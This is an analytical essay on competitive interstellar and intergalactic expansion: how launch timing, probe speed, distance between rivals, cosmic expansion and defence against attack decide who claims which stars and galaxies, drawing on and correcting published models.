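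The incentive to wait also disappears once probes reach a physical speed limit. A later probe can overtake an earlier one only by being faster, so at the limit even a short head start holds at any distance, apart from failures and chance differences on the way. If the limit inside the galaxy is low, actors will reach it early. Suppose it is 80% of light speed. A hundredth of a full Dyson swarm could then launch a probe at every target star in about five and a half months. If the swarm doubles every eight months, an actor that waited for the full swarm would lose more than four years, and its probes would be no faster. Rivals should therefore expect an early race if they think the limit is low, and they have reason to wait only if they think it is high.

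The weaker actor also has a reason to hurry if it fears being shut out. *Interstellar conquests*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the leader could probably limit every other AI system originating on Earth to a negligible share of the stars. A weaker actor that believes this cannot count on being able to launch later. Launching a slow probe that loses most of its targets is better for it than never launching a fast one. The leader can foresee this, so it also has a reason to move early, either by launching or by blocking its rival.

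Growth might also stop for other reasons, such as war or a technical dead end. Kennedy points out that if growth rates change, leaving earlier may be better. In his follow-up paper, *The Wait Calculation* (2013), he treats competition between missions as inevitable and expects no international law to operate in interstellar space. He argues that travellers could escape predatory rivals only by calculating their departure precisely.

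Sandberg recognises that waiting is bad for the weaker actor and says that a stealthy early launch may suit it better. Suppose the weaker actor can reach 50% of light speed and the stronger one 80%. If the stronger actor sees the launch and replies within a month, the overtaking condition puts its probes in the lead after about a tenth of a light-year, well short of the nearest star. The weaker actor reaches Alpha Centauri first only if its launch goes unanswered for about 3.2 years. Each further year without a reply adds 1.3 light-years to the radius of the region it reaches first.

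Patent races have a similar logic. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, show that a tiny head start can make a rival give up at once if the leader can be sure of staying ahead. If each firm sees the other's work only after a delay, the follower keeps competing because it may get ahead before the leader reacts. Its chance of doing so falls to zero as the delay shrinks to zero. A weaker actor in a race for space resources has the same interest in keeping its rival's information out of date.

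Secrecy about progress, as opposed to launches, may lead rivals to launch later. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) compares races in which each side can see the other's progress with races in which it can't. When progress is public, each side fears that the other is about to move and becomes willing to move with less progress of its own. That makes the other side more afraid, and both move early. When progress is private, neither side knows whether the other is close to moving, and on average both wait longer. The first move ends the game in this model, whereas an interstellar launch would not end the competition. Still, the result suggests that openness has mixed effects. If rivals could see each other's launches, the weaker one would gain less from launching early, but if they could see each other's probes improving, both might rush to launch.

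### Gathering resources nearby first

Sandberg's third option is to settle nearby stars and use their resources for a faster launch. He imagines two groups racing to a destination 200 light-years away. The richer group has 80% of the solar system's resources and launches directly at 83% of light speed, arriving after 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 55% of light speed and would take 361 years travelling directly. Instead, it spreads out at that speed in every direction, collects the resources of the stars it reaches, and then makes a second launch.

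The poorer group's settled volume and resources grow with the cube of time. If it spends t years gathering, its second launch has γ = 1 + kt³, where k ≈ 0.0028 for the speeds and star density in the example. Sandberg calculates that the poorer group can arrive after 214 years, 26 years before its rival. It arrives after its rival if it gathers for less than seven years, because it has too little energy, or for more than 40, because the rival's lead is too long. The table shows the group's arrival times, recalculated from his formula. The last column adds 40 years for making the new resources usable.

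| Years spent gathering | Speed of second launch | Arrival if resources are usable at once | Arrival with a 40-year build-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% of c | 302 years | 342 years |
| 7 | 86% of c | 239 years | 279 years |
| 12.5 | 98.8% of c | 215 years | 255 years |
| 20 | 99.9% of c | 220 years | 260 years |
| 40 | Over 99.99% of c | 240 years | 280 years |

The calculation assumes that stars are spread evenly through space, which does not hold over such short distances. At 55% of light speed, the poorer group needs almost eight years to reach Alpha Centauri, so the seven-year minimum implies that it gathers a solar system's worth of resources before it reaches any star. Under the formula, it has gathered about five and a half solar systems' worth after 12.5 years, but the region it has reached by then contains little except Alpha Centauri and the faint Barnard's Star.

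This reduces the gain but doesn't remove it, because Alpha Centauri's two main stars together have about twice the Sun's mass. If the group could use all of that mass on arrival, it could launch again at γ = 3 and reach the destination after about 220 years, still 20 years ahead.

The build-out time is a much bigger problem for the strategy. The 40 years in the table is Sandberg's figure, which he takes from his earlier paper with Armstrong and mentions only in a footnote. With that delay, the poorer group arrives after 255 years at best, 15 years behind its rival. Sandberg accepts that a long build-out could defeat the strategy, and suggests that the minimum distance at which it can work is the distance light travels in that time, here 40 light-years. The true minimum is much greater. A probe at 83% of light speed loses only about a fifth of a year per light-year to one travelling at almost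 the speed of light, so the faster probe needs a very long journey to make up a delay of more than 50 years.

| Build-out time | Shortest journey on which gathering first wins |
|---|---|
| None | 60 light-years |
| 5 years | 90 light-years |
| 20 years | 170 light-years |
| 40 years | 275 light-years |

If the group can use only Alpha Centauri, the last figure rises to about 340 light-years. A five-year build-out would require industry at the new star to double roughly every month, as in the fastest ramp-up considered for the Sun. The strategy becomes very effective at longer distances. Even if its build-out took 40 years, the poorer group would cross 100,000 light-years about 20,000 years sooner than a rival that stayed at 83% of light speed.

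But few rivals would be that slow for lack of energy. The speeds in the example imply that each group launches probes with as much combined mass as the solar system. Sandberg calculates elsewhere that, with total conversion of mass into energy, one solar system could send 5.4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of probes to each of ten billion stars at γ = 3.7. With a cargo of any sensible size, both groups could reach the physical speed limit with their home system's resources, and gathering more would not make their probes faster. Even a high limit would not require much gathering, because the radius an actor must harvest grows only with the cube root of γ. Reaching γ = 100 million takes a region just 464 times as wide as reaching γ = 2.

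An actor with secure access to the Sun would usually do better to keep building there, since it can double its industrial capacity several times before a probe reaches another star. Gathering resources elsewhere makes more sense for an actor that has run out of room at home or lost its sunlight to a rival.

On journeys between galaxies, a probe can also use resources along the way to regain speed. The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, and stopping to launch again restores its speed. Sandberg reports numerical work by Armstrong showing that a stop every billion years extends the range of a probe launched at 50% of light speed from 4.0 to 7.5 billion light-years, which brings more than six times as much space within range. At 80% of light speed, stops extend the range by about 60%, and probes already very close to light speed gain much less.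 Each stop takes few resources because only one probe, plus spares, has to go on. Even a few centuries of building at a stop would hardly matter on a journey of billions of years.

Inside the galaxy, the richer group's best answer is also to send its probes to the nearby stars, claim them, and launch again from there. Sandberg calls launching only at the distant target "a major strategic mistake". The richer group's faster probes, at 83% of light speed, would reach Alpha Centauri in 5.2 years, against 7.8 for the poorer group's. The poorer group would keep that star only if the richer group failed to respond for 2.6 years or had already used all its energy on the distant launch. The richer group could avoid the second danger by holding back the little energy needed for a few small probes.

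## Whether a weaker but nearer actor can beat a stronger but distant one

When two actors launch from different places, the weaker one can win a large territory around its home, because a shorter journey can make up for a slower probe. Suppose a star is 100 light-years from a weak actor and 200 light-years from a strong one, and both launch on the same day. The weak actor's probe travels at 50% of light speed and arrives after 200 years. The strong actor's probe travels at 99% and arrives after 202 years, although launching it took 39 times as much energy per kilogram. Even with unlimited energy, the strong actor could at best tie, because light takes 200 years to make the trip.

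### The territory a nearer actor wins

Let A be the stronger actor and B the weaker one. Each launches at time t, at speed v, towards a target at distance r. B arrives first if

t_B + r_B/v_B < t_A + r_A/v_A

If both launch at the same time, B wins every target for which r_A is more than k times r_B, where k = v_A/v_B. If the two homes are a distance D apart, these targets fill a ball of radius kD/(k² − 1) around B's home. The ball extends D/(k + 1) from B's home towards A and D/(k − 1) in the opposite direction. The table gives the results when A travels at 99% of light speed.

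| B's speed | A's energy per kilogram relative to B's | Radius of B's territory | Extent towards A | Extent away from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of c | 295 times | 0.21D | 0.17D | 0.25D |
| 50% of c | 39 times | 0.68D | 0.34D | 1.0D |
| 80% of c | 9 times | 2.3D | 0.45D | 4.2D |
| 90% of c | 4.7 times | 5.2D | 0.48D | 10D |
| 95% of c | 2.8 times | 12D | 0.49D | 24D |

Increasing its speed from 50% to 90% of light speed takes B about eight times as much energy per kilogram and gives it about 460 times as much volume. A still reaches everything outside the ball first, including targets far behind B, because its higher speed eventually makes up for the extra distance.

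The value of B's territory depends on D, the distance between the actors. If they are on opposite sides of the galaxy and B travels at 90% of light speed, B wins almost half of the galaxy. If they are ten light-years apart, B's territory has a radius of 52 light-years. At Sandberg's figure for the local density of stars, that territory would contain about 2,400 of the 250 billion stars that Armstrong and Sandberg count in the Milky Way.

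### What extra energy can't buy

A cannot exceed the speed of light, so B has a guaranteed minimum territory however rich A becomes. Its radius is γ²(v_B/c)D, where γ is B's Lorentz factor. If B expands at 90% of light speed, this minimum radius is 4.7D, compared with 5.2D when A expands at 99% of light speed. An A already expanding at 99% could therefore reduce the radius of B's territory by only about a tenth, even with unlimited energy.

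In the earlier race between actors with 80 and 20 units of resources, the poorer one lost every target if both spread their resources evenly. If the two start a distance D apart instead, the poorer actor wins a ball of space with a radius of 3.7D, and even a rival with infinite resources could shrink the radius only to 3.5D.

This protection is much weaker at low speeds, where extra energy adds a lot of speed. If the same two actors can power their launches only with fusion, the richer one travels at about 22% of light speed and the poorer one at about 9%, and the radius of the poorer actor's territory falls to 0.45D.

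If dust or gas imposes a maximum speed that both actors can reach, k equals 1 and the boundary becomes a plane halfway between them. Each actor then wins everything nearer to its own home, and the richer one gains nothing by spending more on speed.

### Late starts and late reactions

Suppose both actors travel at the same speed v, but B launches Δ years after A. B's share of the distant targets, averaged over all directions, is then

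(1 − vΔ/D)/2

If the actors are 1,000 light-years apart and travel at almost the speed of light, a delay of 100 years reduces B's share from 50% to 45%, and a delay of 500 years reduces it to 25%. A delay of 1,000 years leaves B with nothing, because A's probes reach B's home just as B launches. From then on, A's expansion is ahead of B's everywhere, whether A is as fast as B or faster, so B can compete only if it launches before A's probes arrive.

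News of a launch also travels no faster than light, so a distant actor that waits for evidence of a rival starts late. Suppose both actors can reach 80% of light speed, but A launches only when it sees B's launch. The delay leaves A with 10% of the distant targets, instead of the 50% it would get by launching at the same time as B. If both can reach 99% of light speed, A gets only 0.5%. A strong actor that suspects it has distant rivals therefore has a reason to launch before it finds any.

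### Why two actors on Earth get no such protection

Light crosses a distance equal to Earth's diameter in about 0.04 seconds. If two actors on Earth have equally fast probes and one launches later by more than that, it loses every target to the other, apart from failures and chance differences on the way. A base elsewhere in the solar system would increase this margin by only minutes or hours.

A base at another star would give the weaker actor some protection through distance. If it launched at 80% of light speed from Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light-years away, while its rival launched from the Sun at 99%, it would win a spherical region with a radius of ten light-years, containing only about 17 stars. A base 100 light-years away would secure about 200,000 stars, because the region's volume grows with the cube of the distance between the two launch points.

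The weaker actor would have to send probes to found the base well before the stronger one launches its own. Suppose the weaker actor's probes travel to Alpha Centauri at 80% of light speed and need five years to build an industry there. The base can then launch probes 10.4 years after the first ones left. The rival's probes take 4.3 years to get there, so the base is useful only if the rival launches at least six years after the weaker actor does. A base 100 light-years away requires a head start of 29 years. If the rival launches sooner, its probes reach the site before the base can launch anything, and they stay ahead unless the base can build faster probes.

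A civilisation around another star therefore gets a territory by launching before anyone arrives, while the weaker of two actors on Earth needs a head start, secrecy or a common speed limit to win anything by racing.

### How the expansion of space changes the race

The distances between galaxies grow as space stretches. Cosmologists therefore use comoving distance, which leaves out the stretching, so that distant galaxies stay at nearly fixed positions. Hanson, Martin and colleagues argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that an expansion that keeps stopping to build new probes from local resources moves at a constant speed in these coordinates, with time rescaled to match. The territories worked out above then keep their shapes, up to the reachability horizon.

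A coasting probe gradually loses speed. For slow probes, *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022) gives a maximum comoving range of about v/(1.7H₀), where v is the probe's starting speed and H₀ is the present rate at which space expands. At half of light speed, which is rather fast for the formula, the range is about 4.3 billion light-years, close to the 4.0 billion that Armstrong found numerically. A coasting probe must start at more than about 3,000 kilometres per second, or 1% of light speed, to get beyond the Virgo cluster.

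Stopping to launch again partly makes up for a lack of energy. A probe launched at 50% of light speed that stops every billion years gets almost as far as one that launches at 80% and coasts, although each launch takes less than a quarter of the energy per kilogram. Stopping more often would hardly help, since in Sandberg's figures stops every billion years extend the slower probe's range by 86% and continual stops would extend it by 90%. Stopping adds the most volume at around 80% of light speed, where it more than quadruples the volume within reach.

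### Claims that a rival can never reach

If an actor settles a galaxy beyond its rival's reachability horizon, the claim is permanent, because nothing the rival sends can ever arrive. Sandberg notes that a slower actor can do this too, if it starts far enough away or early enough.

An actor can reach some targets that its rival can't, in the direction directly away from the rival, if their separation (D) plus the actor's own range is greater than the rival's range. The table shows the minimum separation for this if both launch now and the rival travels at almost the speed of light. It uses Sandberg's horizon of 15.4 billion light-years, though Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts it at 16.5 billion.

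| Speed of the weaker actor | Minimum separation if it coasts | Minimum separation if it keeps stopping to launch again |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of c | 11.4 billion light-years | 7.7 billion light-years |
| 80% of c | 7.8 billion light-years | 3.1 billion light-years |
| 99% of c | 2.1 billion light-years | 0.15 billion light-years |

Usually only a small part of an actor's territory is safe in this way. If two civilisations are a billion light-years apart and both expand at nearly light speed, about 5% of the volume each can reach is beyond the other's reach.

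Other claims become permanent later. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years the expansion of space will have isolated every group of galaxies from its neighbours. For groups a billion light-years apart, this happens after about 50 billion years. If an actor can hold its territory until then, rivals in the other group can no longer reach it. These limits assume that the expansion of space keeps accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. Ord warns that this is not settled science and that the limits might not apply if the model is wrong.

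Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, apply these ideas to groups that want to escape a stronger power. They think such groups would most likely flee at a significant fraction of the speed of light, or expand en masse and claim as much as possible. The stronger power could also expand first to leave the others nowhere to go. They assume that future humans can expand their industry to use any new resources, which makes both escape and expansion fairly easy for any reasonably large group in space.

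Escape beyond the horizon looks much harder for a group that starts from the same place as its pursuers. If the group travels at 99% of light speed and its pursuers at almost 100%, it needs a head start of about 150 million years to reach any galaxy that they cannot. If both travel at almost the speed of light, a head start of one year is enough, but the region that only the group can reach is a shell one light-year thick. That shell would contain about two of the ten billion galaxies that MacAskill and Moorhouse count as reachable, and the journey would take about 400 billion years. A group that needed to escape soon would do better to hide, or to spread out so widely that nobody could pursue all of it.

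Permanent claims also have a drawback for their owner, because the home galaxy loses contact with much of the territory. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates that if the frontier moves at a fraction v of light speed, signals from only 1/(1 + v)³ of the final volume can ever reach home. At 80% of light speed, signals from 83% of the volume can never reach home, and this share rises to 87.5% as the frontier's speed approaches that of light.

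An actor that wants resources only for use at home gets nothing from regions so distant that nothing can come back. Olson uses an example from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI that cares only about its home planet still gathers distant resources for computing and defence. Such an AI should stop expanding when it reaches those regions. The most distant galaxies would then go to actors that care what happens there for its own sake, or to colonies that keep expanding for their own reasons.

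### How far away an alien rival would be

The most natural distant rivals are civilisations from other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes from millions of galaxies could already have reached ours. None seem to have done so, which suggests that expanding civilisations are rare or recent.

Sandberg shows how the distance to the nearest rival depends on how common rivals are. If expanding civilisations appear at random places with an average density of λ per unit of volume, the median distance to the nearest one is

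(3 ln 2/4π)^(1/3) λ^(−1/3) ≈ 0.55λ^(−1/3)

An actor that knows λ should concentrate on targets at distances of about λ^(−1/3). (Sandberg introduces λ as a rate per unit of space and time, but the formula works only if λ is a density in space.) An eightfold increase in density halves this distance. Closer targets are probably unclaimed but few, and rivals will probably have taken the more distant ones by the time the actor's probes arrive.

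If the actor doesn't know λ, its plan depends on which values it considers plausible. Sandberg shows that if it gives equal weight to every order of magnitude of λ, it should prioritize a distance r in proportion to 1/r, which means putting equal effort into each doubling of distance, out to the horizon.

Below a certain density, an actor can ignore aliens altogether. Sandberg prints the condition as λ < (4π/3)/d_h³, where d_h is the distance to the horizon, but this seems to be upside down. The volume within the horizon is (4π/3)d_h³, so it contains fewer than one rival on average only if

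λ < 3/(4πd_h³)

At the printed value, a sphere with a radius equal to the horizon distance, d_h, would contain more than 17 civilisations. With a horizon of 15.4 billion light-years, the corrected limit is one civilisation per 15,300 cubic billion light-years. If the rival is also expanding, the limit is eight times lower, because two civilisations can reach the same galaxy from homes up to 2d_h apart.

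### Fast expanders and common ones

Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, models how many civilisations expanding at once would fill a universe. He uses the mathematics of phase transitions, in which bubbles form at random and grow. Civilisations appear at random places, at a rate that depends on the number of planets old enough for intelligence to evolve. Each expands in all directions at a constant speed until it meets another. After its first probes pass through a region, it needs a time T to put the matter there to use. Olson assumes that all civilisations have reached the limits of technology and that none takes territory from another.

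In Olson's default scenario, civilisations expand at half the speed of light, T is 100 million years, and about one civilisation currently appears per 100 cubic billion light-years every billion years. On these assumptions, civilisations already control about 88% of the universe. One that started today would end up with 0.31 cubic billion light-years on average. Light sent out today will eventually cover 20,000 cubic billion light-years, about 65,000 times as much. The earliest civilisations get several hundred times as much as one that starts today. Olson chose this scenario for its convenient timescales, not because he thinks it is the most probable.

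The model also covers competition between civilisations that expand at different speeds. The share of the universe that each type wins depends on its appearance rate multiplied by the cube of its speed. Expanders that are ten times slower do equally well as a group if they are 1,000 times as common, because a target is then much more likely to have one of them nearby. In one of Olson's scenarios, some civilisations expand at half the speed of light, while others expand at only 1% but appear 100,000 times as often. The product of rate and cubed speed is only 20% lower for the slow type, so the two types compete on fairly equal terms, although each slow civilisation ends up with a tiny territory.

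Expansion speed matters less as the universe fills up. Olson compares civilisations that expand at 52% of light speed and take 100 million years to use what they reach with others that expand at 50% and take only ten million. The faster expanders win more territory if they start early, because they have time to use their speed over long distances. If they start late, rivals are close on every side, and the civilisations that build more quickly do better. A weak civilisation in a crowded region could therefore gain more from building more quickly than from sending slightly faster probes.

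### The grabby aliens model

Hanson and colleagues use a similar model, with three parameters, to estimate how common such rivals are. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at the same speed as other grabby civilisations, visibly changes the regions it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. No new grabby civilisation can arise inside its territory.

One is based on the number of hard steps on the way to advanced life, which are evolutionary changes so unlikely that each would take far longer, on average, than a planet remains habitable. If n such steps are necessary, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. Hanson and colleagues estimate n from the timing of events in Earth's history. For the model as a whole, they use a power of 6 as a middle value and 3 to 12 as a plausible range.

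With that many steps, most advanced life should appear on planets that stay habitable much longer than Earth, which makes humanity strangely early. They explain this by proposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, so anyone who finds it empty must have appeared early. They then estimate the second parameter, the rate at which grabby civilisations appear, by treating humanity's date as typical of the dates on which such civilisations begin.

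The remaining parameter, their speed, is inferred from the fact that we see no grabby civilisations. If they expanded slowly, their territories would fill large parts of the sky long before they arrived. If they expand fast, their probes arrive soon after their light, so most observers they haven't yet reached see nothing. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

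On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe. If they stop expanding where they meet, each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, though the model doesn't cover whether they would fight. Our descendants, if they expand, could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. The middle half of the estimated meeting times runs from 0.5 to 2.2 billion years with a power of 6 and an expansion speed of half the speed of light, and from 0.2 to 0.9 billion years with a power of 12 and three quarters of light speed.

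Their figures also imply a typical distance between civilisations. They count about 70 million galaxies per cubic gigaparsec (a gigaparsec is 3.26 billion light-years). At one civilisation per million galaxies, which is within their range, Sandberg's formula puts the nearest rival's home about 430 million light-years away. Across their full range, that distance runs from 200 million to 1.4 billion light-years.

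On the same count, about 30 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so a grabby civilisation would typically end up with between 1/300,000 and 1/1,000 of what it could have reached alone. The wider universe would be heavily contested, even though no civilisation had a rival nearby. But in the model, even one other civilisation would have existed in the Milky Way only if quiet civilisations outnumbered grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one, so rivals for our own galaxy are likely to come from Earth.

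### How far to trust the estimates

The argument from earliness depends on whether small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. If no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, humanity could be as late as the 10th percentile with six hard steps, which is a little surprising but hardly needs explaining. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity is in the earliest 1%. Hanson and colleagues accept that planets around small stars face problems such as solar flares, but argue that life might take many routes, for example on ocean worlds, where most of these problems matter little. Nobody has found life on any such planet, so their estimate of the density of rivals is closer to a reasoned guess than a measurement.

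Another objection, made in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, is that expansion by machines could be too faint to notice, so an empty sky is evidence against conspicuous civilisations but not against quiet ones. Hanson and colleagues accept that subtle changes would invalidate their estimate of speed, but the rest of their model would hold as long as we would notice being inside someone's territory. Even conspicuous civilisations could be hard to detect before they arrive. In one of Olson's scenarios, they expand at 94% of light speed and take 800 million years to transform what they reach. They already control 98.8% of the universe, yet observers in only 2.5% of the remainder can see any sign of them.

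The appearance rate also rests on a single data point, humanity's own date, and on the assumption that this date is typical. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), by Olson, and *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), by Olson and Ord, instead use the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. This suggests that many civilisations reach humanity's stage, but the number of expanding rivals still depends on what fraction of them expand. Tristan Cook published a replication and extension of the grabby aliens model in April 2022 (EA Forum, *grabby aliens* page). Citing Cook's work among others, Olson calls collisions between expanding civilisations "even quite likely", depending on how persuasive one finds this reasoning.

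Most of these models also give every civilisation the same speed, which *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) lists among its limitations. They are therefore little help in working out how a slower humanity would do, but comparing arrival times gives a rough answer. Suppose humanity expands at 80% of light speed and a neighbour 430 million light-years away starts at the same time at 99%. Humanity's territory extends about 190 million light-years towards the neighbour, compared with 215 million if the two were equally fast. Humanity loses much more on the far side, where the neighbour now arrives first at anything beyond 1.8 billion light-years.

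A short delay matters very little against a rival this far away. If humanity waited 1,000 years before launching at nearly light speed, its boundary with an equally fast neighbour would move by about 500 light-years out of 215 million. With the same delay, it would lose every target to a rival on Earth with equally fast probes.

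## Whether a claim can be held

The discussion of races so far assumes that an actor keeps whatever it reaches first. Sandberg defends this assumption with a scorched-earth argument. An actor that can turn matter into energy can also waste it, so a defender about to lose a system can destroy its resources. The invader would then have used resources on the attack and gained none. An invader that wants only resources, and believes the defender would do this, has no reason to attack.

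### When the threat of destruction works

Suppose the resources are worth V to the invader, the attack costs C, and the defender destroys everything with probability p. The attack is worthwhile if

(1 − p)V > C

A 50% chance of destruction is enough to deter an attack that uses up half of what the resources are worth, but if the attack uses up only 1%, the chance has to be at least 99%. An actor with a Dyson swarm can send a probe for far less than 1%, so the threat of destruction protects a claim only if the defender also has other ways to make an attack use more resources.

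The threat may also be hard to believe, because a defender who carries it out loses everything it was trying to keep. Stone similarly doubts that a superpower shut out of space by its rival could convince anyone it would bring about its own destruction unless it got half the galaxy. An AI system might be more convincing if its owner programmed it to destroy everything automatically and let the invader inspect the program. But an invader could still demand a tenth of the resources, and a defender would probably rather give up a tenth than lose everything.

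Sandberg allows for one exception, an invader that wants something other than resources. A dominant group that sends police probes after dissidents wants to stop them from using a system, so a defender who destroys the system achieves the group's goal.

Stars are also hard to destroy, so scorched earth protects factories and stockpiles much better than it protects sunlight. Milan Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, limits the argument to resources other than the star. Pulling Earth apart would take about a week of the Sun's entire output, and pulling Jupiter apart would take about 170 years of it. Much of the debris would remain for the invader to collect. Sandberg's defender could in principle convert the star into energy too, but doing so within a year would require releasing energy 15 trillion times as fast as the Sun does.

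### War between two galaxies

If destruction is not a reliable threat, a claim is only as safe as its defences. The AI researcher Beren Millidge analysed the most developed case in November 2025, and Rob Wiblin presented the analysis in a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. A different civilisation controls each galaxy, uses the energy of all its stars and has nothing useful left to invent.

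The attacker's most powerful weapon is a laser beam. Wiblin gives its power as 10³⁵ watts, the output of about 260 million Suns. It travels at the speed of light, so the defender gets no warning. The beam would take about two milliseconds to deliver the 2.2 × 10³² joules needed to pull Earth apart against its own gravity, which is about a thousand times longer than the "few microseconds" Wiblin gives.

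A larger error concerns the size of the mirror. Millidge suggests that mirrors thousands of kilometres across could focus the beam on a target a few hundred kilometres wide. But light spreads out as it travels. A mirror of diameter D produces a spot of radius

r = 1.22λL/D

where λ is the wavelength and L is the distance. For visible light, a spot 300 kilometres wide in the next galaxy requires a mirror about 10¹¹ metres across, almost the width of Mercury's orbit. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, uses the same formula but puts the mirror at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, which is at least a thousand times too large.

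The error makes little difference for a planet. The table shows how long beams with a total power of 10³⁵ watts would take to deliver Earth's binding energy.

| Mirror diameter | Width of spot | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 29 million km | 3.2 hours |
| 10,000 km | 2.9 million km | 2 minutes |
| 100 million km | 290 km | 2 milliseconds |

The smaller mirrors' spots could overlap, so the mirrors would not have to work as a single instrument. This also answers the critique's objection that nobody could synchronise mirrors across a galaxy during a battle.

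The beam's main weakness is that it relies on old information. The attacker sees each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit anyway, but a habitat that changed its velocity by one kilometre per second in a random direction could be anywhere within about 17 light-years of its predicted position by the time the beam arrives. Melting a metre of iron takes roughly ten billion joules per square metre, so the full beam would need about 250 years to sweep that whole region and about two billion years to sweep the entire disc of the Milky Way.

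Millidge therefore advises a defender to take hydrogen out of its stars and spread it among billions of habitats on changing courses. The habitats would have to move far from any star, because the beam would still heat everything inside it to about 2,600 K when spread over a circle 750 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun.

Fast projectiles solve the attacker's aiming problem because they can search for targets as they approach and steer towards them. But they travel more slowly than light, so one launched from Andromeda at 90% of light speed would arrive about 278,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender can make it miss without destroying it, by using a laser to disable its steering and push it slightly sideways. One objection in the critique is that pushing a billion-kilogram projectile aside would take about 10²⁰ joules. But launching that projectile takes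 about 10²⁶ joules, so even by that estimate the defender uses about a millionth of the energy the attacker does. The attacker's best response is to send huge numbers of small projectiles and decoys, timed to arrive together.

Only an invasion fleet can take territory as well as destroy it, but it has to slow down first. Its exhaust would point towards the defender and be visible for thousands of years. By Sandberg's formula, slowing down from 90% of light speed requires a launch mass of 4.4 kilograms per kilogram delivered with a perfect rocket, and about 240,000 kilograms with a fusion rocket. This is far more than Wiblin's estimate that the equipment for slowing down roughly doubles the load. A magnetic sail would save the fuel but glow as it slowed the ship. The fleet would then face an enemy with all its industry nearby, so Wiblin expects invasion to be useful only late in a war. Small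 self-replicating probes have a better chance, because a few that slipped through could build weapons inside the defender's galaxy.

Wiblin concludes that attackers would lose more than they gained from conquest, so each galaxy would probably belong to whoever settled it first. This would not hold if the attacker valued destruction for its own sake or the defender hadn't prepared.

The conclusion still holds after the corrections, because it depends on aiming being delayed and deflection being easy. But it applies only to a civilisation that has given up living around stars. Dyson swarms and planets would still be easy targets, and a defender who wanted to keep using them would be much less secure.

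### What distance and equal strength hide

Millidge accepts that attack and defence are more evenly matched between neighbouring star systems. The table shows how much warning a defender gets if it sees a projectile being launched.

| Distance | Projectile at 90% of light speed | Projectile at 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light-years | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |
| 100 light-years | 11 years | 1 year |
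| 4.3 light-years | 6 months | 16 days |

Dodging also works less well at short range. When a beam from Alpha Centauri reached the solar system, the attacker's information would be only 8.6 years out of date. In that time, a habitat that changed its velocity by one kilometre per second could have moved less than twice the distance from Earth to the Sun. Sweeping the whole area would take the energy one star puts out in 70 days, compared with 65 billion years for the same search between galaxies.

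The critique's other main complaint is that assuming equal sides makes the result circular. This goes too far, since a model with equal sides could just as well have favoured the attacker. But the assumption leaves out the cases that matter most in a race. If a fast ramp-up has left one actor thousands of times stronger, no advantage from defending is likely to make up for the gap.

A standard model of battle shows how unequal numbers affect the result. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) applies Lanchester's equations to disputes between a planet's occupants and would-be colonisers. If R is the attacker's force and G the defender's, then

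dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

where g and r measure how effective each unit of the two forces is. It follows that rR² − gG² stays constant during the battle, so the attacker wins if rR² is greater than gG². Numbers count more than effectiveness because they enter as a square. If each defending unit is five times as effective as an attacking one, an attacker with twice the defender's force loses, but one with three times the force wins and keeps two thirds of it.

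These simple equations assume that all forces fight at once, and the paper warns that real warfare is more complicated. An attacker whose ships arrive in small groups would do worse.

### How a settlement's age changes the balance

Stone argues in his essay on the three stages of competition that whether a claim can be held depends on how far the star system has developed. A newly arrived settlement may be a single factory on an asteroid, and he expects fights between spacecraft at this stage to strongly favour the attacker. He thinks this period lasts about 20 years, until the settlers have a primitive Dyson swarm. If they start with one square kilometre of solar collectors and double the area every eight months, after 20 years they have more than 150,000 times humanity's present power supply.

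Until then, a rival doesn't need a special weapon, because any fast interstellar craft is a weapon of mass destruction, as Korhonen (2013) points out in *MAD with aliens?*. A 15-tonne probe that hit its target at 80% of light speed would release the energy of about 215 billion tons of TNT, 33 times Korhonen's figure for the world's nuclear arsenal. A rival could send one probe to hit the settlement and another to replace it. The rival would have to find the factory first, and the settlers could make this harder by quickly building copies on other asteroids.

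How many settlements a rival would catch at this vulnerable age depends on where the rival started. Suppose two actors from Earth have equally fast probes and one launches seven months after the other. The follower's probes arrive seven months after the leader's at every star in the galaxy. At eight-month doublings, the leader's settlements would have grown only 1.8-fold since landing, so the leader could still lose any of them. At monthly doublings they would have grown 128-fold, which makes the leader's position much stronger.

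A faster leader has more time to prepare at distant stars. In the earlier race between probes at γ = 8 and γ = 2, the leader is 20 years ahead at about 136 light-years from home. Only about 42,000 stars are closer than that.

If two actors start 1,000 light-years apart and both travel at nearly the speed of light, their probes arrive within 20 years of each other only in a narrow zone, about 20 light-years thick on the line between their homes. Nearly everywhere closer to its own home, the weaker actor would have decades or centuries to build defences before the stronger actor's probes arrived. Distance therefore helps a weaker actor hold its territory as well as reach it first.

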